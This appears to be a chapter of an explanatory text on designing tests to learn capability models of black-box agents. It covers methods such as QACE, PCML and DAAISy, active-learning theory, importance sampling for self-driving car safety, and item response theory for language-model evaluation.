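QACE describes the cafe with five kinds of fact, each either true or false: the robot's arm is empty, its battery has charge, it is at a certain location, an item is at a certain location, and the robot is holding a certain item. For each kind, a small function works out the answer from raw data, such as the coordinates and angles of every object. What QACE learns about a command is a rule written in these facts. This is the rule for picking up an item:

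| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The arm is empty, the battery has charge, and the robot and the item are at the same location |
| Effect with probability 0.7 | The robot holds the item, so its arm is no longer empty and the item is no longer at the location |
| Effect with probability 0.2 | The battery loses its charge |
| Effect with probability 0.1 | Nothing changes |

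A rule like this is a compressed capability model. In a cafe with four locations and five items, where the robot holds at most one item at a time, the facts can combine in 18,432 ways. A full table would need a row for each combination, but one rule covers them all and still applies if the cafe buys more plates. However, the rule does not distinguish cans from plates. If the robot drops plates more often, the tester needs another fact, such as "the item is a plate", to express that.

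### Three candidates at a time

QACE begins with empty rules and fills them in one fact at a time. Each fact can appear in two places in a rule, the preconditions and the effects. For each place, QACE forms three candidate models that differ only in how they treat the fact there. In the preconditions, the fact must be true, must be false or doesn't matter. In the effects, the command makes the fact true, makes it false or leaves it unchanged.

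Five facts allow 3⁵ = 243 different preconditions for picking up an item. QACE settles the facts one at a time, so it never compares more than three candidates at once. The number of tests therefore grows in proportion to the number of facts times the number of commands.

Suppose QACE is working out whether picking up an item requires battery charge. The candidates make these predictions when all the other preconditions hold:

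| Candidate | With charge | Without charge |
|---|---|---|
| Charge must be present | The robot can pick up the item | It can't |
| Charge must be absent | It can't | It can |
| Charge doesn't matter | It can | It can |

If the charged robot picks up a can, QACE discards the candidate that says charge must be absent. To choose between the other two, QACE has to test the robot at the same table with an empty arm and a flat battery. Picking things up drains the battery 20% of the time, so one possible plan is to repeatedly pick up the can and put it back until the battery is flat, which takes five pick-ups on average. The robot then tries to pick up the can again. If it can't, charge is a precondition.

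One failed attempt would be weak evidence that charge matters, because even a charged robot fails to pick up the can 30% of the time. In the experiments, QACE had the subject carry out each plan five times. If charge didn't matter, the robot would fail all five times in only about one case in 400.

### Finding a plan that separates two candidates

Verma and colleagues call a test distinguishing if two candidates predict incompatible results for it. This is a yes-or-no property, unlike expected information gain. They chose it because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of states, so scoring every plan is impractical. They lose little by this, since any distinguishing plan the robot can complete rules out at least one of the three candidates.

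To find such a plan, QACE keeps two copies of the cafe in memory, one for each candidate. It applies the same commands to both and looks for a point where one candidate allows the next command and the other forbids it, or where some fact becomes true in one copy and false in the other.

Trying command sequences one by one is slow when there are many objects. QACE instead turns the search into a standard planning problem, with disagreement between the copies as the goal, and runs an existing planning program that can handle actions with several possible outcomes. The program outputs a policy, which gives a command for each state the robot may reach. In one of the paper's examples, the robot starts at a table with a soda can, a plate and a bowl. If its arm is empty and there is an item on the table, it picks up the item. If it is holding an item and isn't at the dishwasher, it goes there. If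 it is holding an item at the dishwasher, it puts the item in.

Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem always has a solution when the candidates differ in only one place. The real subject may still fail at a command partway through the plan, and then the result doesn't count against either candidate, so QACE has to start again from another state. To make this rarer, QACE explores using the rules it has already learned and collects states in which commands have worked. In the worst case, the search for a usable state takes exponentially long, though this didn't happen in the experiments.

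### Possible effects first, probabilities second

At first QACE ignores the probabilities and learns only which effects are possible. A single run can disprove the claim that an effect is impossible. Once the battery has died during a pick-up, for example, QACE can discard any candidate in which that never happens. But it would take about 530 runs to tell reliably whether the battery dies 20% or 25% of the time. There are also infinitely many possible probabilities, so the tester could never eliminate all the wrong ones.

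The tester also needs the list of effects before it can count how often each one occurs. When the robot picks up a can, three facts change at once, and QACE has to treat them as a single effect. It then estimates the probability of an effect by dividing the number of times it occurred by the number of times the command ran.

QACE does this with the runs it has already recorded. Every command appears in at least one plan for each fact in each place, so five facts and five runs per plan give at least 50 attempts to pick something up. Suppose the preconditions held in all 50, and the robot picked up the item 34 times, lost its charge 11 times and did nothing 5 times. The estimates are 68%, 22% and 10%, and the first has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points.

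Unlike Tong and Koller's program, QACE adds no imaginary samples, so it assigns zero probability to any effect that has not occurred in its tests. If the robot breaks an item in 2% of pick-ups, there is a 36% chance that 50 attempts include no breakage. KL divergence would then be infinite. Verma and colleagues instead measure error by variational distance, the average gap between the true and the learned probabilities over a set of test cases, and the omission would barely increase it. An owner who cares about breakages would want many more than 50 attempts.

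### What the theorems promise

Verma and colleagues prove two theorems about QACE. Both assume that rules of this kind, written in terms of some set of facts, can describe the subject exactly.

One guarantee is that every precondition and effect QACE learns is real, provided the tester's vocabulary contains only facts that appear in the system's true preconditions and possible effects. If the vocabulary contains all of those facts, QACE also finds every precondition and possible effect. A tester with no fact for battery charge would still learn correctly that the arm must be empty, but its rule would leave out the need for a charged battery. The proof also assumes that every possible effect occurs at some point, which a limited number of runs can't ensure.

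The other theorem is that the estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of runs per plan grows without limit. It requires a complete vocabulary, a correct list of effects, and at least one state in which the tester can tell all the effects apart. Suppose wiping a table either just cleans it or also makes it wet. If the table was already wet, the two effects look the same, so the tester must count only the runs that began with a dry table. The theorem doesn't specify how many runs the tester needs for a given accuracy.

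### Five simulated agents

The experiments took place entirely in simulation. These were the subjects:

| Subject | Kinds of fact | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Cafe robot | 5 | 4 |
| Warehouse robot that stacks boxes | 8 | 4 |
| Driving agent that can get flat tyres | 4 | 2 |
| First responder at fires and medical emergencies | 13 | 10 |
| Elevator controller | 12 | 10 |

QACE learned a model of each subject from one problem with at most seven objects. Verma and colleagues then checked each model on problems with twice as many objects, and the variational distance was close to zero for all five subjects.

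They compared QACE with GLIB, a program that Chitnis and colleagues published in 2021. The comparison covered every subject except the cafe robot, whose software was incompatible. GLIB sets goals far from the starting state, has the agent try to reach them, and learns rules from what happens. One version, GLIB-G, sets goals for particular objects, and the other, GLIB-L, sets general ones. Each method had 30 runs per subject, with a limit of four hours.

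QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as GLIB-G to reach the error at which GLIB-G stopped improving. It also finished sooner on three of the four subjects. Once GLIB-G learned something wrong, it often kept repeating the same plan, so it never came across the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. GLIB-L took so long to choose its goals that it ran few tests before time was up.

GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot. Verma and colleagues say this is because the robot has only two commands, one of which always has the same result, so a few observations are enough. But elsewhere they list four commands for it: pick, place, stack and unstack. Their explanation fits the driving agent better. That agent can only drive, which may cause a flat tyre, and change a tyre, which always works.

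The error measure in this comparison was also rough. The learned model drew an outcome at random for each of 3,500 test cases, and every mismatch with the recorded outcome counted as an error. Even a perfect model of the cafe robot's pick-up rule would be counted wrong 46% of the time, because two independent draws from the same probabilities often differ. The best method is therefore the one whose score is closest to a perfect model's, rather than to zero.

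The four subjects in the comparison are based on problems from planning competitions, and their true rules have the same form as those QACE learns, so the theorems' main assumption holds by design. The cafe robot is a harder test because its software deals with continuous positions and plans its own arm movements. QACE still learned an accurate model of it. Verma and colleagues did not compare QACE with a tester that ran random plans, so the results don't show how much of QACE's advantage comes from choosing distinguishing plans.

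### Subjects that don't list their commands

QACE needs a list of command names, but someone who can give a robot any instruction in plain English doesn't have one. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) had already described a way to build the list from recorded behaviour, but only for agents whose actions always have the same result. A workshop paper by Verma, Karia and colleagues (2023), *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity*, addressed the problem for agents whose actions have varying results.

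The fullest treatment so far is *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025). Its tester, PCML, first explores a simulator at random and records which facts change. Each change becomes a goal that PCML can ask the subject to achieve. For instance, if a location goes from dirty to clean, PCML can ask the subject to make that location clean.

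PCML's rules can also include "or", which QACE's preconditions cannot. In one example, a cleaning robot needs its vacuum and must either have charge or be at the charger. A QACE precondition would have to require having charge, require being at the charger, or leave both out, and each of those rules would be wrong in some states.

PCML uses two models to choose tests. The pessimistic model applies a rule only in states where the tester has seen it hold, and the optimistic model applies it wherever no observation contradicts it. Suppose the robot has cleaned a room when it was charged and at the charger, and failed when it was neither charged nor at the charger. For a charged robot in the hallway, the optimistic model predicts a clean room and the pessimistic model doesn't, so a plan that leads there is worth running. PCML runs each plan 25 times.

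Bramblett and colleagues compared PCML with a tester that learned in the same way but ran random sequences of 30 commands. One subject was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, in a grid world with keys, locked doors and lava. There, PCML's error was about 60% lower than the random tester's. In a simulated block-stacking task with a conventional planning program as the subject, the random tester needed 19 times as many executions as PCML to reach the same error.

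The learned rules showed some odd behaviour. When the GPT-4.1-mini agent started in the northwest of the grid, it got a blue key from the southwest 80% of the time, but it failed when it started near the key. When it had to go to the northwest, it succeeded 10% of the time and also picked up a key and opened a door for no reason. SayCan, a robot arm controlled by a small Llama model, put a green block on a yellow one in about 6% of attempts and picked up the whole tower in 40%.

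PCML's advantage was smaller with erratic subjects, because a plan rarely led them where the tester wanted. With SayCan, PCML's error was only about 20% lower than the random tester's. PCML also lacks one of QACE's strengths, because it learns about particular objects and places, and its model doesn't carry over to a larger grid. Bramblett and colleagues tried to learn rules that applied to all objects of a kind, but those rules predicted badly, since the GPT-4.1-mini agent could pick up the key from some areas and not from others with the same layout.

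### Hidden facts and real robots

QACE also assumes that the tester always knows whether each fact is true. In the battery test, a faulty gauge could show charge when the battery was flat, and QACE might then permanently discard the right candidate. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes OHCAM, a method that can learn rules from noisy observations. OHCAM needed fewer interactions than earlier methods in tests that included a physical Kinova Gen3 robot. Noise is easier to handle than a fact that no sensor detects, because repeated observations can average out random errors but can't reveal the missing fact.

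Someone also has to supply PCML's vocabulary of facts in advance, though Bramblett and colleagues point to several lines of research on learning suitable facts automatically.

QACE can in principle work without a simulator when mistakes are harmless. Verma and colleagues leave open when it is safe to run its plans on a real agent. Their warehouse robot, for example, sometimes destroys a box while handling it, and a tester that hasn't yet learned this can't know to avoid it. Repeating a plan is also harder without a simulator, which can restore the starting state at once. In a real cafe, someone has to put the plates back after every run. PCML relies on the simulator even more because it must be able to return to any earlier state.

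### Retesting an agent that has changed

A software update can make a finished model wrong, but probably not all of it. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a rover that could collect rock samples with its battery half full, but needs a full battery after an update. Mission planners who don't know this will send it out for samples it can't collect.

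The DAAISy program starts with the old model and a short record of the updated agent's behavior. It uses the record to identify the parts of the old rules that may no longer hold and tests only those, again with three candidates for each part.

New abilities are easy to spot this way. If the record shows the rover collecting a rock with a quarter of its charge, the old rule must be wrong. The record doesn't show lost abilities as directly, because an agent that can no longer do something just does something else. Nayyar and colleagues therefore have the agent take the shortest route it can find to each goal. If the old model predicts that four steps are enough and the agent takes six, the agent has probably lost an ability, and DAAISy tests the first step where the two routes differ. This works only for agents that reliably find the shortest route. An agent that makes pointless detours, like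 the GPT-4.1-mini agent with its unneeded key, would cause false alarms.

Nayyar and colleagues tried this on six simulated agents. With half of the rule parts changed, these are the average numbers of tests that DAAISy used and that a tester starting from scratch needed for the same accuracy:

| Agent | Parts in its rules | With the old model | From scratch | Tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 6.5 | 15 | 57% |
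| Miconic | 36 | 7.7 | 32 | 76% |
| Satellite | 50 | 9 | 34 | 74% |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 11.4 | 40 | 72% |
| Termes | 134 | 27 | 115 | 77% |
| Rovers | 402 | 61 | 316 | 81% |

The saving reduces accuracy. DAAISy had only ten steps of the updated agent's behaviour to work from, and it keeps the old version of any part that those steps don't contradict. When more than half of the parts had changed, its models were at least 70% correct for five of the six agents. The tester that starts from scratch gets everything right if it keeps testing. Nayyar and colleagues don't say how large a change has to be before starting again is better.

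Their agents always do the same thing in the same state. But an update to a subject like the cafe robot could change only the probabilities of its actions' effects. If its success rate at picking up items fell from 70% to 50%, every precondition and possible effect would stay the same, and no single run would contradict the old model. Even if the tester knew the old rate exactly, it would need about 44 new pick-up attempts for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

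## Why can chosen tests teach faster than watching?

Choosing tests helps when it changes which situations the cafe robot faces. The tester can narrow down where the robot's limits are, create rare situations on demand, and separate conditions that normally occur together. Asking for a run doesn't in itself make that run more informative. Detecting a fall in the robot's success rate from 70% to 50% takes about 44 pick-ups, whether the tester or the customers order them.

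### Closing in on a limit

Suppose a robot lifts every parcel below a certain weight and none above it, and the limit lies somewhere between 0 and 1,000 grams. A tester who wants to know the limit to within a gram starts with a 500-gram parcel. If the robot lifts it, the tester tries 750 grams next, and if not, 250. Each test halves the remaining range, so after ten tests the range is 1,000 / 2¹⁰, or about 0.98 grams.

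A tester that picks weights at random wastes most of its tests. Once the robot has lifted 600 grams, testing a 200-gram parcel gives no new information, but the tester is as likely to pick it as any other. After n random tests, the gap between the heaviest parcel lifted and the lightest one left behind averages about 2,000/n grams. Narrowing the gap to one gram therefore takes about 2,000 tests.

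The difference grows with the precision required. To find the limit to a tenth of a gram, the first tester needs three or four more tests, while the second needs 18,000 more.

### Creating rare situations

Suppose a household robot handles 20 objects a day, and one in 1,000 is a wet wine glass. To see 30 wet wine glasses, an observer has to watch about 30,000 runs, which takes just over four years. A tester that can wet a glass needs 30 runs. Even then, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points if the robot succeeds half the time.

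Random testing from a list of 24 situations would need about 720 runs, so it gets most of this benefit too. Here, being able to set the conditions matters much more than adapting to earlier results. No situation was rare for the NAO robot, so rarity can't explain why chosen tests beat random ones there.

### Separating conditions that occur together

Suppose a ball-kicking robot meets large balls only on grass and small balls only on synthetic turf. It always kicks the small balls and never the large ones. The cause could be the size of the ball or the grass, and watching another 10,000 kicks won't help, because both explanations predict the same results. A tester that can set the two conditions separately needs only the two missing combinations:

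| Small ball on grass | Large ball on synthetic turf | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kicks it | Fails | The robot can't kick large balls |
| Fails | Kicks it | The robot can't kick on grass |
| Kicks it | Kicks it | Only the combination defeats it |
| Fails | Fails | Either one is enough to defeat it |

With more variables, the number of experiments needed depends on how many variables the tester can vary at once. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) considers a tester who wants to know which of N variables directly affect which others. In each experiment, the tester sets some of the variables at random and observes the rest. If the tester can randomise only one variable at a time, the known bound is N − 1 experiments. If the tester can randomise any number at once, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are always enough, and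 in the worst case that many are necessary.

For 16 variables, randomising several at once reduces the number of experiments from 15 to 5. The tester numbers the variables from 0 to 15 in binary, which takes four digits, and runs one experiment per digit, randomising every variable that has a 1 in that position. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment the tester randomises one of them and leaves the other alone. If the other variable responds, the randomised one affects it. If it doesn't, either the influence runs the other way or there is none, and a fifth experiment settles such cases. A tester that can randomise at most four variables at a time needs seven experiments.

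Each "experiment" here is a batch of runs large enough to show reliably which variables are related. The theorem also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the others, that the way the data were collected doesn't distort them, and that no variable affects itself through a loop. A capability tester usually has an easier problem because it knows the direction of influence, for example that the turf can affect the kick but not the other way around.

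### Learning rates, and what noise does to them

Learning theorists measure how quickly a learner's error falls with more examples. The error, ε, is the share of situations in which the learner predicts the wrong result. According to *Activized Learning* (2011), a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples when there is no noise, and 1/ε² in the worst case. For an error of 1%, that means 100 or 10,000 examples, multiplied by a constant that depends on the problem. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) describes the worst-case error as shrinking like 1/√n after n examples, so halving it takes four times as many. The tester with the parcels halves its error with every test, so it needs only about log₂(1/ε) tests.

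The freedom to choose tests can't hurt a learner that uses it well, because the learner can always take the examples in the order they arrive and do what a passive learner would have done. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) makes this point and shows that the size of the gain depends on two numbers. The VC dimension, d, measures how many different patterns of results the candidate rules can produce. The star number, s, is the largest number of situations the tester might have to check one by one because, for each of them, some rival rule differs from the true one there and nowhere else in that set. Without noise, choosing clearly helps when s is much smaller than d/ε, where ε is the error rate the learner is aiming for.

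For the parcels, s is 2 and d is 1. At an error of one in 1,000, d/ε is 1,000, far larger than s, and choosing reduces the number of tests by more than 99%. Suppose instead that the robot can lift all but one of 1,000 unrelated objects. Then d is still 1, but s is about 1,000, because success with one object is no evidence about the next. A tester that works through the list finds the exception after about 500 tests on average, while one that draws objects at random, with repeats, needs about 1,000, so choosing only halves the number of tests.

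Noise at a constant rate only partly reduces the advantage of choosing tests. Suppose a camera misreports one lift in ten, whatever the weight. Each test then provides at most 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so the ten tests become about 19, plus a few more for a reliable answer. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* gives a similar general result. If the less likely result of each test has a probability of at most b, choosing helps when s is much smaller than (1 − 2b)d/ε. With b at 0.1, that limit is only a fifth lower than it would be without noise.

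The damage is much greater when the robot's success rate falls gradually as the parcels get heavier. A tester that closes in on the limit then ends up testing where each lift is nearly a coin toss. Suppose the chance of lifting a parcel of weight x follows an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^((x − L)/w))

where L is the weight the robot lifts half the time and w sets how gradual the fall is. If the tester knows w, estimating L with a standard error of one gram takes about 4w² tests near L, or about 1,000w tests spread at random over the whole range:

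| How the success rate falls | Chosen tests | Random tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10 | 2,000 | 200 |
| From 90% to 10% over 44 grams (w = 10) | 400 | 10,000 | 25 |
| From 90% to 10% over 440 grams (w = 100) | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |

In the last two rows, the ratio stays the same whatever precision the tester wants. Halving the error takes four times as many tests with either method, so choosing tests speeds up learning by a constant factor but no longer changes how fast the number of tests grows with precision.

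*Adaptivity to Noise Parameters in Nonparametric Active Learning* (2017) studies learners that don't know the shape of the curve in advance. It describes the noise by a number, m, which is larger when fewer situations have a success rate near 50%. For a single condition, a curve without sudden jumps, and m between 0 and 1, the extra error from imperfect learning shrinks like n^(−(1+m)/3) for a passive learner and n^(−(1+m)/(3−m)) for an active one. At m = 1, reducing this extra error to 1% takes on the order of 1,000 passive examples or 100 chosen ones. At m = 0, choosing doesn't improve the rate, and both learners need about a million examples.

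### Subjects that remember

A subject's response can also depend on what happened earlier. The simplest model of such a subject is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them according to its inputs.

Suppose a robot vacuum has one button that switches it from off to slow, slow to fast, and fast to off. The tester can see only whether it is moving. It moves after one press and after two, so these could be the same state. One more press from each shows that they differ, because the vacuum keeps moving in the first case and stops in the second. After three presses, it behaves as it did at the start, so the tester concludes that it has three states.

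Dana Angluin turned this idea into a general method in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987). Her algorithm uses two kinds of query. The first determines what the machine does after a given sequence of inputs, which a tester can answer by trying the sequence. The second checks whether the current model of the machine is correct and, if it isn't, returns a sequence on which the model fails. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest sequence returned.

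Learning from given examples is much harder. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine consistent with a given set of examples is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed that an efficient way to learn these machines from random examples would break RSA encryption. The obstacle is computation, so collecting more examples doesn't remove it.

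Angluin's second kind of question, which asks for a sequence on which the model fails, is essential. A lock that opens after the right four digits has only a handful of states, but someone who can only try codes will need about 5,000 attempts on average. A robot's tester has nobody to supply such a sequence, but it can run random sequences and look for mistakes in the model. Angluin showed that this is enough to learn a model that is probably close to correct. The method also assumes that the machine always responds to the same sequence in the same way, which real robots don't.

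### Testing self-driving cars

The worst outcomes in driving are so rare that watching for them takes an enormous number of miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the tester needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

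n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3.0 / r

American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so n for injuries is only 3.9 million miles.

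Engineers can shorten this by making dangerous encounters more frequent and then reweighting the results, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one drive in 10,000. The car under test crashes on 2% of those drives and never on any others. Its true crash rate is two per million drives, so collecting 30 crashes takes 15 million drives. If simulated drivers cut in on one drive in ten, it takes only 15,000. The raw crash rate is now far too high, at two per 1,000, so the tester multiplies each crash by a weight:

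weight = probability in normal traffic / probability in the test = 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001

Two per 1,000 times 0.001 is two per million, the true rate.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) describes an early simulation of lane changes that reduced the driving needed to estimate a crash rate from 47 million miles to about 4,000. Whole journeys are harder because they contain many decisions by other drivers, and the weights for all those decisions multiply. Suppose the tester doubles the probability of a risky move from 25% to 50% at each of 20 moments. The weight at each moment is then 0.5 or 1.5, so the weight of a whole drive can range from a millionth to more than 3,000. A few drives with huge weights would dominate the estimate. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) remedies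 this by altering only the critical decisions and leaving the rest of the traffic natural.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make those alterations. Their simulated cars behave like recorded human drivers nearly all the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move with a probability the network has learned. On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed 3.2 times per 1,000 runs in the altered traffic, compared with 1.6 times per 10 million in natural traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within their margins of error. Measuring the rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in natural traffic but 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

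The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, compared with 25 million and 21 million for natural traffic. These counts don't include the simulated driving used to train the network. The virtual drivers react to the car during a run, but they don't change their strategy in response to earlier results. The test plan is therefore fixed in advance, and the saving comes from control over rare events.

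As with any reweighting, the estimate depends on an accurate model of normal traffic and can't cover conditions missing from the tests. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather, so their estimates don't apply to driving in fog.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) checked their traffic model against five years of crash records from Michigan. Simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles and real ones had 3.00. The researchers then tested Autoware, an open-source driving program, for about 3,500 simulated laps of a small town. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Accelerated tests aren't necessary to show that a driver is this bad, since 10,000 miles of ordinary traffic would produce about 30 crashes. At the human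 rate, 30 crashes would take 10 million miles, so accelerated tests save more driving as cars get safer.

Liu and colleagues also ran a kind of driving licence test with 14 set scenarios, and Autoware passed six. It avoided pedestrians in all 50 cases at a crosswalk but hit one in 26 of 33 cases away from a crosswalk. The laps revealed problems that had not appeared in the scenarios. For example, the car froze in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at one position. Autoware's developers then fixed this fault.

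By 2026, watching driverless cars on the road could supply the 275 million miles in RAND's test in about 16 months. That is the pace of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. This doesn't show that Waymo has passed the test, which requires that nobody die, because the company's comparison with human drivers counts deaths together with serious injuries. Its cars had about three crashes that caused either, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58.

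An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Austin was the only one of the study's four cities where the robotaxis had a higher crash rate than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

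These miles came from a service already carrying passengers, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to launch it. Anyone deciding whether to release a system still needs chosen tests.

### When random experiments win

*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, reports simulations in which choosing experiments at random worked best. Groups of five or ten simulated scientists studied an artificial world whose observations had 20 or 100 measurable properties and fell into as many as 30 clusters. In each experiment, a scientist set one property to a chosen value and the simulation generated the rest. The scientists then updated their theories, which were small neural networks trained to compress an observation into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them.

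Some groups sought confirmation by testing close to observations that their theories already explained well, while others sought falsification by testing close to ones they explained badly. Others tested where two scientists' theories disagreed, sought novelty by testing as far as possible from anything they had seen, or chose experiments at random. In 9,060 simulations, random choice led to the most accurate theories of the world as a whole. Novelty came second, ahead of disagreement and falsification, and confirmation came last.

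The scientists would not have noticed this, because the confirming scientists' theories fit the data they had collected best, while those of the random and novelty-seeking scientists fit their own data worst. Scientists who let a theory guide their tests kept testing near earlier observations, so their data became less varied and easier to explain. The novelty seekers collected varied data, but much of it was untypical of the world. Random choice produced data that were varied and fairly typical.

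Dubova and colleagues tested whether theory helps when data are scarce or when the theory is already good. Novelty seekers who began after a single random observation had no advantage early on and were behind by the time their group had collected 40 to 60 observations. Giving each scientist up to 100 random observations beforehand didn't change the ranking of the strategies.

Two features of the simulations limit how far the result extends. First, the random scientists were also experimenting, since they set a property to a value they chose before each observation. The result is therefore evidence for random testing over theory-driven testing, but not evidence against testing in general. Second, the theories were too small to capture a complicated world fully, so each was a compromise that depended on the mix of data. A tester that learns each row of a capability table separately doesn't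 have this problem, because extra tests of wet glasses don't change its estimate for dry ones. Researchers who test self-driving cars also collect untypical data on purpose, but unlike the simulated scientists, they weight the results to correct for it.

Dubova and colleagues accept that some active learning methods work faster than random sampling. They argue that these specific algorithms rarely match the strategies scientists follow, and that they can mislead when their assumptions are wrong. For example, Tong and Koller's tester did worse than random sampling when its prior was confident but wrong. Testing where theories disagree resembles how QACE picks plans on which its candidates differ. But each time the robot completes such a plan, QACE permanently discards at least one candidate, so it can't keep returning to the same disagreement.

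Even the search for the heaviest parcel assumes that a robot that lifts one weight can lift everything lighter. Suppose the limit is 700 grams, but the gripper also slips on parcels between 200 and 250 grams. The tester tries 500 grams, then 750, then 625, and finds the limit in ten tests without ever trying a parcel light enough to reveal the fault. Twenty extra parcels of random weight would miss the fault 36% of the time, and 60 would miss it 5% of the time. Ten chosen tests and 60 random ones are still only 70 tests, compared with 2,000 for a tester that picks every weight at random. The simulated scientists also ran a tenth of their later experiments at random and still did badly, but they mixed those results in with the rest. The parcel tester should keep its random results separate and use them to check the model.

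## How much testing does this save on current robots and language-model agents?

For a robot with one sharp weight limit, ten chosen tests were as informative as 2,000 random ones. In studies of current systems, the saving ranges from about tenfold to none. It depends on how much the subjects differ, whether the tester has results from earlier subjects, and what the tester wants to know.

### Robots that take effort to set up

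A robot policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Comparing four policies on 29 tasks means testing 116 combinations, most of them several times. A person has to put the objects back after every run, and changing the task can mean clearing the table or bringing in another robot.

Anwar and colleagues try to estimate the whole grid while running only some of the tests. They train a small neural network on the results so far to predict how each policy will do on each task. The network receives the wording of the task in numerical form, so a result for "pick up an apple" also changes its prediction for "pick up an orange". They give the verb four times the weight of the whole sentence, because otherwise tasks with the same object came out similar even when the actions differed.

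For each combination, the network predicts a success probability if the task is pass-or-fail. For scores such as progress through the task, it predicts a mixture of two bell curves, because robots tend either to fail completely or to get at least part of the way.

The tester makes ten predictions for every combination, each time with a random part of the network switched off. If the ten disagree, a run should be informative. The tester turns this disagreement into an expected information gain and then allows for the effort of changing the set-up:

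score = expected information gain / (λ × switching cost + 1)

The number λ sets how much switching effort counts. If the task stays the same, the switching effort is zero and the score equals the gain. If λ times the switching effort is 3, the tester divides the new task's gain by 4, so it stays with the current task until it would learn less than a quarter as much from another run there as from a run on the new one. This usually happens eventually, because the tester learns less from each repeat. But the rule is greedy, meaning it looks only one step ahead, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that this is often not enough.

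They tried the method on four sets of recorded results, drawing a stored result whenever the tester asked for a run:

| Data | Policies | Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMSTER | 5 | 81 | Progress through the task |
| OpenVLA | 4 | 29, on two kinds of robot | Success or failure |
| MetaWorld policies | 10 | 50, simulated | Success or a continuous reward |
| MetaWorld checkpoints | 11 versions of one policy, saved during training | 50, simulated | Success or a continuous reward |

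Chosen tests gave clearly better estimates of each policy's average performance on each task than random tests did, often at a lower cost. They only marginally improved how well the predicted distributions as a whole fitted the recorded results, and the larger improvements on some data did not carry over to the rest.

This is odd for pass-or-fail tasks, where the success rate determines the whole distribution. One possible reason is that the second measure, like KL divergence, penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a few overconfident predictions could worsen the overall fit even as the averages improved. The HAMSTER data can't settle the question, because each combination was run only once and Anwar and colleagues had to assume how much the results would vary.

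The number of policies also affected which plan worked best. With the four or five policies in the real-robot data, setting up each task once and running every policy on it was generally more efficient. With the ten or more policies in simulation, choosing each combination of policy and task separately usually gave better averages for the same testing effort.

The results are curves, with no single figure for the saving. Choosing tests saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 on Liao and colleagues' robot arm, which gives a better idea of how large the saving is.

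### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Testers of language models often have something that robot testers lack, which is a record of hundreds of earlier models answering the same questions. Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, uses such records to place subjects and questions on one scale. A common version gives the chance that a subject passes an item as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

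Here θ is the subject's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. The parcel robot's S-shaped curve is the same, with the robot's limit as the ability and the parcel's weight as the difficulty.

Because all the answers depend on one ability, each result changes the tester's predictions for every other item. Khadke and Veloso's tester, by contrast, learned each row of its table separately.

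How much an item helps to pin down ability depends on its Fisher information:

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

The information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. With a equal to 1, a standard error of 0.3 takes this many items:

| Chance of passing each item | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
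| 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 53 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 124 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1,123 |

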